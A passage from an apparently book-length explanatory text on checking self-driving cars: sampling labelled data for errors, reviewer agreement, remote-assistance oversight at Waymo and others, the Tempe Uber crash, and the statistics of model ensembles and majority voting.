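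Ten documents are enough for feedback but not for measurement. Even if all ten were clean, the error rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Checking a fixed percentage of each batch has a different weakness, because it gives less protection when the batch is small. Suppose reviewers check 20 per cent of a batch in which a fifth of the labels are wrong, twice the limit in *MultiWorldBench*. A batch of 100 items, with 20 checked, passes about 18 per cent of the time, while a batch of 1,000, with 200 checked, almost never passes.

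A developer can save work by checking items one at a time and stopping as soon as the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this with CoNLL 2003, a text dataset in which 6.4 per cent of sentences contained an error. Under their stricter standard, an inspector needed to check about 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. For a set of film reviews whose 2 per cent error rate fell between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, the average was 462 instead of 682. These savings come from calculation and simulation, and the researchers say someone still needs to try the method in a real labelling project. The developer must also set the stopping rule beforehand, because one who keeps adding items until the result looks good will accept too many bad batches.

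Batch checks are unsuitable for proving very low error rates. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 has one wrong label, and reviewers would have to check 950 items to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. A developer can instead combine clean samples from many batches, as long as the labellers and the guideline stay the same.

### Sampling by hazard

American school buses have a stop arm that swings out while children get on or off, and other drivers must then stop. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 shows a school bus with its stop arm out. A random sample of 3,000 frames contains 0.3 such frames on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. Even if every one of these school bus frames had a wrong label, the sample would probably contain no errors. Reviewers could then correctly conclude that fewer than 1 frame in 1,000 is wrong without learning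 whether the school bus labels are right.

Finding 3,000 frames with extended stop arms by random selection would take 30 million frames. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the data into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The rule of three then applies within each stratum. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety specialists applying it this way to age and sex groups. If reviewers find no wrong labels in 3,000 frames with extended stop arms, the rule puts the error rate for such frames below 1 in 1,000. If the dataset has only 500 such frames, reviewers can check them all.

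"Stratified" can also mean dividing data into training and test sets with the same proportions of each label and condition, which is how Abbaspour and colleagues use it. That procedure doesn't help here because school buses remain as rare in the test set as in the original data. To learn about them, a developer has to make them a larger share of the sample than they are on the road.

Each additional stratum requires more checks. Four kinds of lighting, four of weather, five of road and three degrees of concealment make 240 combinations, and 3,000 clean frames from each would mean 720,000 checks. Developers should therefore begin with the ways the car could hurt someone. Abbaspour and colleagues describe two methods for this. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through the data requirements with prompts such as "no", "less" and "wrong", which might lead them to notice that pedestrians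 at night are missing. In fault tree analysis, they work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, including gaps in the data.

Meeting a numerical target doesn't ensure that a dataset contains the hazards. Two example requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues call for at least 2,200 test frames and at least 10,000 fully labelled images, and a dataset could meet either without containing a school bus. Another excludes pedestrians who are more than 70 per cent hidden, so no sample from a dataset that follows it could show how well people had labelled a child almost completely hidden behind a parked car.

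Finding the frames for a stratum is harder than defining it. If a developer searches for the label "school bus", the search will omit every bus that labellers overlooked or called a truck. Location and time depend less on the labels, so reviewers could also search frames recorded near schools when children arrive and leave. Abbaspour and colleagues show a selection program that uses map data and matches images to written descriptions. The image matching may still miss unusual buses, so an ordinary random sample of the remaining frames is worth keeping. It also gives reviewers some chance of finding a hazard nobody thought to list.

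Dividing frames into strata can reduce the number to check when one group is known to have more errors. Suppose a fifth of the frames are from night drives, and errors are five times as common there. If the overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, then by Sergeant's formulas the rate is about 2.8 in 1,000 at night and 0.56 in 1,000 by day. A sample split equally between night and day needs about 1,800 clean frames to rule out that overall rate, instead of 3,000. But if errors are equally common by day and night, 1,800 clean frames support only a claim that the rate is below 1 in 600.

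When developers combine strata into one figure, they must weight each stratum by its share of the data. Combining the strata's upper bounds can also make the result too high. With 300 clean frames from each of ten equally large strata, every stratum has an upper bound of 1 per cent, and so does their average, but the 3,000 clean frames together support a bound of 0.1 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this as pessimism that compounds when people combine bounds from the rule of three.

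### Two reviewers and their shared misses

A second reviewer should raise the detection rate, but the size of the increase depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of errors.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are errors that neither can see, such as pedestrians too dark to make out on the screen. Of 100 errors, 10 are invisible to both. Each reviewer misses another 10 of the remaining 90, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, both reviewers miss 90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1 of the 90. In total, both miss about 11 of the 100 errors, nearly three times as many as if all their misses were independent.

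| Reviewers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if 10 per cent are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |

When all the reviewers miss some of the same errors, the third reviewer finds only one more error in 100, and adding more reviewers would never bring the total missed below 10.

Agreement between such reviewers can create false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a program that treats each agreeing judgment as independent evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the reviewers share a lasting bias. Under some conditions, asking for a new label helps when another verdict on the existing label does not. Their method for choosing between these requests reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65 per cent, compared with a method that tracked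 bias and correctness separately. This gain is modest and may differ for driving data, because the experiments used simulations and text.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many errors they have both missed. The method, capture-recapture, is familiar from counting wild animals: catch and mark some, release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one reviewer finds 80 errors in a set of images, the other finds 70, and 56 are the same. The second reviewer found 56 of the first one's 80, or 70 per cent. If she also found 70 per cent of all errors, her 70 finds imply a total of 100:

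N ≈ (80 × 70) / 56 = 100

Together the reviewers found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different errors, so about 6 should remain.

This works only if each reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other finds it. In practice, both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate is too low. If the images contain another 20 errors that neither reviewer can see, the counts of 80, 70 and 56 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 100. But the true total is 120, and 26 errors remain instead of 6. Finding those 20 errors takes a different kind of evidence, such as lidar measurements of a solid object where both reviewers saw only a dark patch in the camera image.

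## Reviewing the car's decisions, after the drive and during it

A car trained on good labels can still drive badly, so developers also have people review its decisions. Reviewers can replay an event as often as they like after a drive, but by then any harm has already happened. Someone reviewing decisions during the drive may still prevent harm, but often has only seconds to understand the scene.

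### Choosing which events to watch

In February 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week without a human driver. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 200,000 hours of driving, which would take 5,000 people working 40 hours a week to watch. Developers therefore use programs to search the logs, which record what the sensors measured and what the software decided.

Hard braking is easy to search for because a program can flag every moment when the car slowed faster than a set limit, say 4 metres per second each second. Finding near misses requires a measure of how close two road users came to colliding. A common one, time to collision, divides the gap between them by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If the program flags anything under three seconds, reviewers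 will see this event along with many harmless ones, but they will miss it if the limit is 1.5 seconds.

Programs also flag requests for remote assistance and takeovers, in which a person at the wheel takes control from the software. Complaints prompt reviews of other events. In September 2026, a woman in Philadelphia photographed a Waymo that seemed to have nobody at the wheel, although the company is not allowed to drive there without a safety driver. PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026) reports that the state transport department told Waymo to investigate. Waymo checked about two dozen instances of its cars driving near the junction where she took the photograph, all within 24 hours of it, and said that each car had a driver. Waymo was reviewing its own records, so the public has to rely on the company's account.

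Developers also review the work of remote assistants. Seven companies described how they do this in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, records every session and analyses any crash that happens during one, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, creates a ticket for review when an assistant makes a proposal. Tesla audits selected sessions every week and also checks requests at random, which can catch wrong answers that led to no visible trouble.

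### Grading an event and replaying it

Reviewers grade flagged events so that engineers can deal with the worst first. ISO 26262, the car-electronics standard, has a scale for possible injuries: S0 for none, S1 for light or moderate injuries, S2 for severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 for injuries that may well be fatal. For a near miss, reviewers must estimate the injuries a collision would have caused. A bump that would only dent another car could break a cyclist's leg. Two reviewers may disagree about the estimate, and a developer can measure their agreement with kappa, as with labels.

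Takeovers are harder to grade because nobody sees what the software would have done if the safety driver hadn't taken control. Engineers can find out by loading the recorded scene into a simulator, letting the software drive on from the moment of the takeover, and checking whether the simulated car hits anything.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven in Arizona with safety drivers. Of the 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 happened on the road. The other 29 happened only in simulations of what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over, so a count of real collisions would have missed them.

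The result depends on how the simulated road users behave. In the recording, the real ones were responding to a human driver who had braked or swerved. If engineers replay those movements, a simulated pedestrian may walk into the side of a car that a real one would have seen. If they use a model of how people react, the pedestrian may get out of the way more reliably than a real person would. The choice of method can therefore determine whether the simulation of a given takeover ends in a collision.

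Engineers also rerun old events with new software. Fortune (2019) reported that after the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's own claim about a scene its engineers had studied closely. A fix for one crash may not work when a pedestrian crosses at a different angle, so a useful test also varies the pedestrian's speed and path and the lighting.

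### Returning the findings to the training data

Once reviewers understand an error, it enters the usual loop of relabelling and retraining. Engineers also keep the event as a test for later versions, because a change that fixes one kind of error can bring back another.

Answers from remote assistants can become training data as well. Motional, a robotaxi developer, wrote to Markey that path plans reviewed by people can become "high-confidence training data". About 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6 per cent did by March 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. However, the company gave only percentages, so the number of interactions about obstacles may not have fallen. It would be unchanged if total interactions had grown fifteenfold.

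A plan that an assistant approved by mistake would also enter the training data, and the software could learn to repeat the mistake without requesting help. Developers therefore need to audit these plans like any other labels.

### Errors that raise no alarm

A car that drives past a stopped school bus at a steady speed may not brake hard, touch anything or prompt a complaint. Reviewers will not see the error unless a program checks for that offence. This is selection bias, because reviewers see only flagged errors, which may differ from the rest.

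Suppose a fleet makes 100 serious errors in a month, of which 60 trigger an alarm, and reviewers recognise 54 of those. They appear to catch 90 per cent of errors, but they miss 46 of the 100. If engineers then fix everything the reviewers found, the number of alarms will drop sharply, while the 40 errors that trigger no alarm will continue. Fewer alarms are therefore weak evidence that the car drives more safely.

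Crashes can go unrecorded too. In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office published questions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, about whether Tesla's automatic reporting misses crashes that happen without a data connection or that damage the car's communication system. If it does, the missing crashes would include some of the most violent. Another question was about Tesla's safety statistics for "Full Self-Driving", its driver-assistance feature. Tesla counts crashes that happen within five seconds of the system disengaging, while federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. Tesla's statistics would therefore leave out a crash ten seconds after the driver takes over, even though federal reporting would cover it. The questions do not establish that Tesla had missed any crashes.

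A random sample of ordinary driving can reveal silent errors. If reviewers watch 3,000 random one-minute clips (50 hours of driving) and find no errors, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 1 minute in 1,000 contains one. But a fleet that drives 200,000 hours a week could still have errors in up to 12,000 minutes of driving each week. So reviewers also need samples chosen by hazard, as they do for labels.

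### Supervising a car while it drives

A person can supervise a moving car from the driver's seat or from an office. Companies employ safety drivers to sit in test cars and take over when the software makes a mistake. Waymo's safety drivers keep their hands off the wheel during automated testing but must be ready to grab it at any moment. Owners of cars with Level 2 automation have much the same job, but they usually have no training and nobody else checks whether they do it. Remote assistants respond to queries sent by driverless cars but usually cannot steer or brake them.

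| | Safety driver | Supervising owner | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The road and the software's display | The road and the car's display | Live video and a computer image of what the software has detected |
| Time available | Sometimes only a second or two | Sometimes only a second or two | Usually several seconds |
| If the response is late | The car may crash | The car may crash | The car waits or decides for itself, and may block traffic |
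| If the response is wrong | The car may crash, or brake for nothing | The car may crash, or brake for nothing | The car may reject the advice or follow it |

The person in the driver's seat has to watch a system that almost always works, and people are bad at this. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in one-second steps, and report the rare occasions when it took a double step. They missed about 15 per cent in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent after that.

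A safety driver may have to wait much longer before needing to intervene. If the car needs the driver to intervene once in 10,000 miles and the driver covers 100 miles a shift, that is once in 100 shifts. Better software makes the wait longer and probably makes the driver less ready to take over.

People also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people riding in a simulated automated car at 70 mph to resume control. With no emergency, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels between 63 and more than 800 metres. Drivers react faster when they see danger, but those who take the wheel quickly may not yet understand what is happening.

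Supervising owners show the same weakness on real roads. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002 Investigation* (2024), NHTSA sorted 467 crashes involving Teslas with Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance feature. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The figures don't measure how often owners intervene in time, because those drives don't produce crash reports.

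Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, is a separate problem. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with students on a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. They followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

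The participants were students rather than trained assistants, and the task was not driving. But some remote assistants work similarly. Motional's cars propose a plan that the assistant can approve or replace, and May Mobility's assistants also approve choices the car proposes. If the plan looks reasonable, an assistant may approve it without searching the video for a reason to refuse.

### The operator in Tempe

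The Tempe crash shows the danger of a company relying on a person's attention without checking it. Besides the software errors described above, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines how Uber supervised its operators.

According to the NTSB, the road was dry and lit, and the operator had been working in the car for about 19 minutes. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that she had spent 34 per cent of her time in the car glancing at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and that she last glanced at it about six seconds before the crash. At 39 mph, a car travels about 105 metres in six seconds.

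Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking during automated driving. The one-second delay in Uber's own braking left only 0.2 seconds before impact, too little for anyone to respond to a warning. So the operator had to see the pedestrian herself, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

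The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the collision. It also blamed Uber for handling risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and failing to deal with automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from trusting a system that usually works. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's actions and decisions.

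Uber had earlier put two people in each test car, then removed the second. Cameras filmed the operators, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. Even a small random check could have revealed the problem. If an operator looks at her phone 34 per cent of the time, a reviewer who checks ten random moments from the drive has only a 1.6 per cent chance (0.66¹⁰) of never seeing her do it.

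### How Waymo's remote assistance works

The car's software decides when to contact remote assistants, so they don't have to watch continuously for danger. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a building site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software sends a request to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. A remote assistant looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D image of what the software has detected, and can rewind the recording.

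ABC15 reports that the agent answers the question, often by choosing from several options. In more complicated cases, the agent can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path. The software then checks the advice against its current sensor data and accepts or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to follow a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

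The software keeps driving while it waits for the agent, and in most cases resolves the question before the agent answers. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds". After answering, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and talks to police and passengers.

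Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. Human Progress takes this ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. Seventy agents couldn't remotely drive the whole fleet, but if each request took 30 seconds, an assumed figure, they could answer up to 8,400 an hour, or one per car about every 21 minutes. The ratio also doesn't show how many requests concern something dangerous.

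### When many cars ask at once

A small pool of agents works as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents will be busy. If every car instead sent a request every five minutes, Waymo would need 300 agents, and with only 70 the queue would keep growing.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a human agent to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that the surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

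Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to work out which car should move first. An agent who dealt with one car at a time might not have been able to free any of them.

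Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars therefore make fewer requests, but the change also removes a human check that Waymo had added out of caution. Whether this is safe depends on how often agents had corrected the software at such junctions, which Waymo did not publish.

Other events could produce similar surges. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says she expects motorcades, protests and road closures to cause severe jams if Waymo opens in Washington. Waymo replied that it had been testing on the city's streets for almost two years with trained drivers at the wheel. Those drivers can take over at once, so the tests can't show how the remote agents would cope if dozens of empty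 cars stopped together.

### The Senate inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. His office published the results on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The latency figures below are one-way delays in sending information between car and assistant, and exclude the time a person takes to think.

| Company | Where assistants work | Can they drive the car? | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
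|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, but a few can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 in the United States, 250 abroad |
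| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies count differently. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. That objection to counting requests is fair, but it doesn't apply to the share of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, which Markey had also asked for. None of the companies gave an error rate for its assistants, although at least Waymo measures the correctness of their answers.

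Markey's office was particularly concerned about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half the total and hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and certifies them for each type of request, and that agents in the United States handle the most complex cases. Waymo's certification could test knowledge of American traffic rules more directly than an American driving test, but the public can't judge whether it does without seeing the tests or the results.

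An agent's distance from the car matters less than the report suggests. The report cites research that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it also says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Messages from Waymo's agents abroad take 100 milliseconds longer than those from its American centres, and a car at 25 mph moves about a metre in that time. If the agent takes five seconds to answer, the car could move 56 metres, so it matters far more that the software checks the advice against the current scene. Latency is a more serious concern for Tesla, whose staff may steer a car directly, and Tesla did not disclose its latency.

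The companies all claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when an assistant proposes a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, but less so when the software requests help with something it can't work out, because it may have no grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a case in Austin in which an agent in Michigan wrongly answered that a school bus's signals were not active, and the car drove past the bus.

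Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. His letter to the agency, like the report, argues that the companies' refusal to disclose how often people help raises questions about "their AVs' true level of autonomy". But a car may request help often because it is overcautious, or rarely because it doesn't recognise when it is confused, so a regulator would also need to know what happened when the car made no request.

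### Does human oversight make the car safer?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee automated decisions. It argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give a false sense of security while shifting responsibility away from those who build and choose the systems. The paper is about government, but its argument closely fits the Tempe crash. Uber made a lone operator the main safeguard without citing evidence that one person could stay attentive for a whole shift. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

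Defenders of remote assistance reply that it requires much less of people. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) argues that a well-designed car should recognise the limits of its competence and seek help, because otherwise it must freeze or guess. He compares this to a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher. But he thinks assistance from abroad makes accountability harder, and he criticises the industry for saying so little about it.

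The comparison with Tempe supports his main point. A remote assistant gets a specific question when it matters, while Uber's operator had to notice that something was wrong. But the assistant can help only if the software detects its own uncertainty. If it classifies a pedestrian as a road sign with high confidence, it won't send a question.

How well assistants answer depends partly on how the developer words the question. An assistant has to look at the cones to answer "Which lane do the cones close?" but may quickly say yes to "Approve this path?" The available answers should include "I can't tell" so that an assistant with a blurred image doesn't have to guess. Developers should also be careful about rewarding speed, because an assistant who worries about her average time has a reason to accept the car's suggestion. Waymo measures how long its agents take as well as whether they are correct,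 and Motional measures the time its agents need to connect and resolve a request.

Developers can measure agents' errors during training. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo trains its agents with recordings of real events, recertifies them every six months and suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. The certification firm TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's programme. Immediate suspension may remove careless agents, but it could also discourage others from reporting their own mistakes. A developer could mix recorded scenes with known answers into agents' ordinary work, much as label reviewers are tested with labels from which boxes have been deleted, and publish how often agents get them wrong.

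Asking a second assistant can catch some mistakes, but it also makes cars wait needlessly more often. Suppose cars at dark junctions send 10,000 requests asking whether a police officer is directing traffic, and there is an officer in 1,000 of the scenes. Each assistant misses 2 per cent of the officers and reports one in 2 per cent of the other scenes. With one assistant, the cars receive 20 dangerous answers and 180 that make them wait needlessly. If two assistants must both answer "no" before a car proceeds, and their mistakes are independent, the dangerous answers fall to 0.4 on average, but the needless waits rise to about 356. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit. If half of the officers each assistant misses are missed by both, about 10 dangerous answers remain. The second assistant also spends time that another car may need, so developers would have to reserve this procedure for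 the most dangerous questions.

When nobody answers, or the answers conflict, the car needs a safe default. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without any response, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stop in a safe position, and the company can send staff to help. Such defaults protect the people in and around the car better than guessing, but a stopped car can still endanger others. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) and School Bus Fleet reported that during a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer had to get into a stalled Waymo and drive it out of the way. Stopping therefore works as a default only if the car can find a place out of the way, or if someone can reach it quickly and move it.

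## What averaging models gains, and the limit set by shared errors

A second model can process the same camera frame as the first in a fraction of a second, whereas a second remote assistant may take several seconds to answer a question. Developers can therefore run an ensemble while the car drives. They can average the models' estimates of quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, or count votes on yes-or-no questions such as whether there is an obstacle in the lane. Errors that the models share limit how much either method helps.

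### The variance of an average

Suppose M models each estimate the distance to the car ahead. The variance σ² of a model's errors is their average squared deviation from their mean, and it measures how widely they scatter. The correlation ρ between two models' errors is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together, and 0 if they are unrelated. If every model has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the covariance between any two models' errors is ρσ².

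The variance of a sum is the sum of the M variances plus a covariance for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(sum) = Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²

The average is the sum divided by M, so its variance is smaller by a factor of M²:

Var(average) = σ²/M + (M − 1)ρσ²/M = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Only the second term shrinks as M grows. With ρ = 0.5, five models leave 0.5σ² + 0.1σ², or 60 per cent of a single model's variance, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50 per cent. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the error of the five-model average has a standard deviation of 1.55 metres, compared with 0.89 metres if the errors were independent.

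| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

The percentages show how much of a single model's variance remains. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between AI agents, gives the same derivation and adds that ρ can stand for the average correlation when it differs between pairs of models. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the limit as a number of independent models. M correlated models are equivalent to M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. At 0.1, a thousand are equivalent to about ten.

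Reducing the correlation can therefore help more than adding models. Three models with a correlation of 0.2 leave less variance than any number with a correlation of 0.5. *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter, describes a method that averages many decision trees and reduces the correlation between them by limiting each branching to a random selection of the input variables. On a test set of emails, a random forest misclassified 4.88 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for trees that could choose from all the variables. Correlations between trees in a random forest are typically 0.05 or lower. Correlation is harder to reduce in vision networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found correlated errors in some cases even between networks with separate training data and designs.

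Ideally, the models' errors would be negatively correlated, so that they offset each other. But the variance of their average can't be negative, so the average correlation between the errors of M models can't fall below −1/(M − 1). This limit is −0.25 for five models and about −0.01 for a hundred. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Li, Paffenroth and Berthiaume, 2021) gives the same bound for the correlations between models' answers.

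A developer who estimates ρ from a test set must correlate the models' errors rather than their outputs, because two good models' distance estimates are strongly correlated when both follow the true distance. *Random Forests* defines ρ differently, as the correlation between two trees' predictions for the same input across repeated draws of the training data. For any one training set, the trees vary independently, so the correlation comes entirely from the data they share. Adding trees averages out the random choices made in training, but not the peculiarities of the training set.

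### Common bias and useful spread

Averaging also does not reduce any bias that all the models share. Suppose a labelling rule leads every model to place the car ahead 1 metre too far away on average, and each model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 1 + 4 = 5 square metres. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it to 3, with the 1-metre bias unchanged.

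Boosting, another way to build ensembles, can reduce bias by training models in sequence to correct the errors of earlier ones. But it measures those errors against the labels, so it can't correct a bias in the labels.

A second formula shows what averaging gains on a single input. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. If y is the true distance, qᵢ the estimate of model i, and q̄ the average estimate, then

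(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. This follows because, for any set of numbers, the average of their squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. Here the numbers are the members' errors, qᵢ − y.

Suppose the car ahead is 40 metres away, and three models estimate 38, 40 and 45 metres. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. The ensemble's estimate is the average of the three, 41 metres. The models' squared distances from that estimate are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 9.67 − 8.67 = 1. The second model was more accurate than the ensemble, but the developer couldn't have known in advance which model to trust.

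If the models instead estimate 44, 45 and 46 metres, they agree closely, but their average is 5 metres more than the true distance to the car ahead. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 25, compared with an average of 25.67 for the individual models. Averaging reduces the squared error by only 0.67, which is the models' spread.

Since the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Wood and colleagues complain that people often wrongly cite this result to explain why all ensembles work, when it holds only for squared error and a plain average. They prove counterparts for several other measures of error, but when the measure is the number of wrong answers, whether disagreement helps depends on the true labels. If three models vote and one disagrees with the other two, the majority overrules it, which helps if that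 model is wrong and hurts if it is right.

Making models disagree as much as possible can make their combined estimate less accurate. For example, adding random noise to one model's distance estimates would increase the spread between models, but it would increase their average error by more.

### Majority voting and the jury theorem

The usual argument for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the number of voters grows (kept odd to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where the true side is almost certain to come up more than half the time if there are enough tosses.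 *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if both answers are equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining such votes is wrong less often.

Take five independent models that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three models out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The majority is wrong 0.12 per cent of the time, and a single model is wrong about 43 times as often.

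Now suppose that all five fail together on 1 per cent of inputs, while each is still wrong 5 per cent of the time overall. On the other 99 per cent of inputs, each must be wrong 0.04/0.99, or 4.04 per cent of the time. If those errors are independent, the same formula gives a wrong majority on 0.062 per cent of these inputs. The total is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00062 ≈ 0.0106

The majority is now wrong 1.06 per cent of the time, nine times as often as with independent errors. Adding more models can lower this rate by at most 0.06 percentage points, because every added model fails on the same 1 per cent of cases.

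Models can fail together without communicating. *Jury Theorems* explains that common causes, such as shared evidence, make votes correlated. Models in a car may receive the same frame with the same glare, and may have learned from the same labels. Each model may be right far more than half the time in ordinary frames but usually wrong in glare, where adding models makes a wrong majority more likely. *Odds Law* proves that, for models that differ only by chance once the shared causes are known, the majority's error rate approaches a limit as more models are added. That limit is the probability of circumstances in which each model is more likely to be wrong than right.

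The correlation between two models' errors doesn't reveal how often such circumstances arise. In the example with common failures, it is 0.19. Another ensemble could have the same correlation because 21.5 per cent of inputs are difficult. On those, each model errs about 23 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and on the rest it never errs. Each model is again wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, but a majority vote gives very different results:

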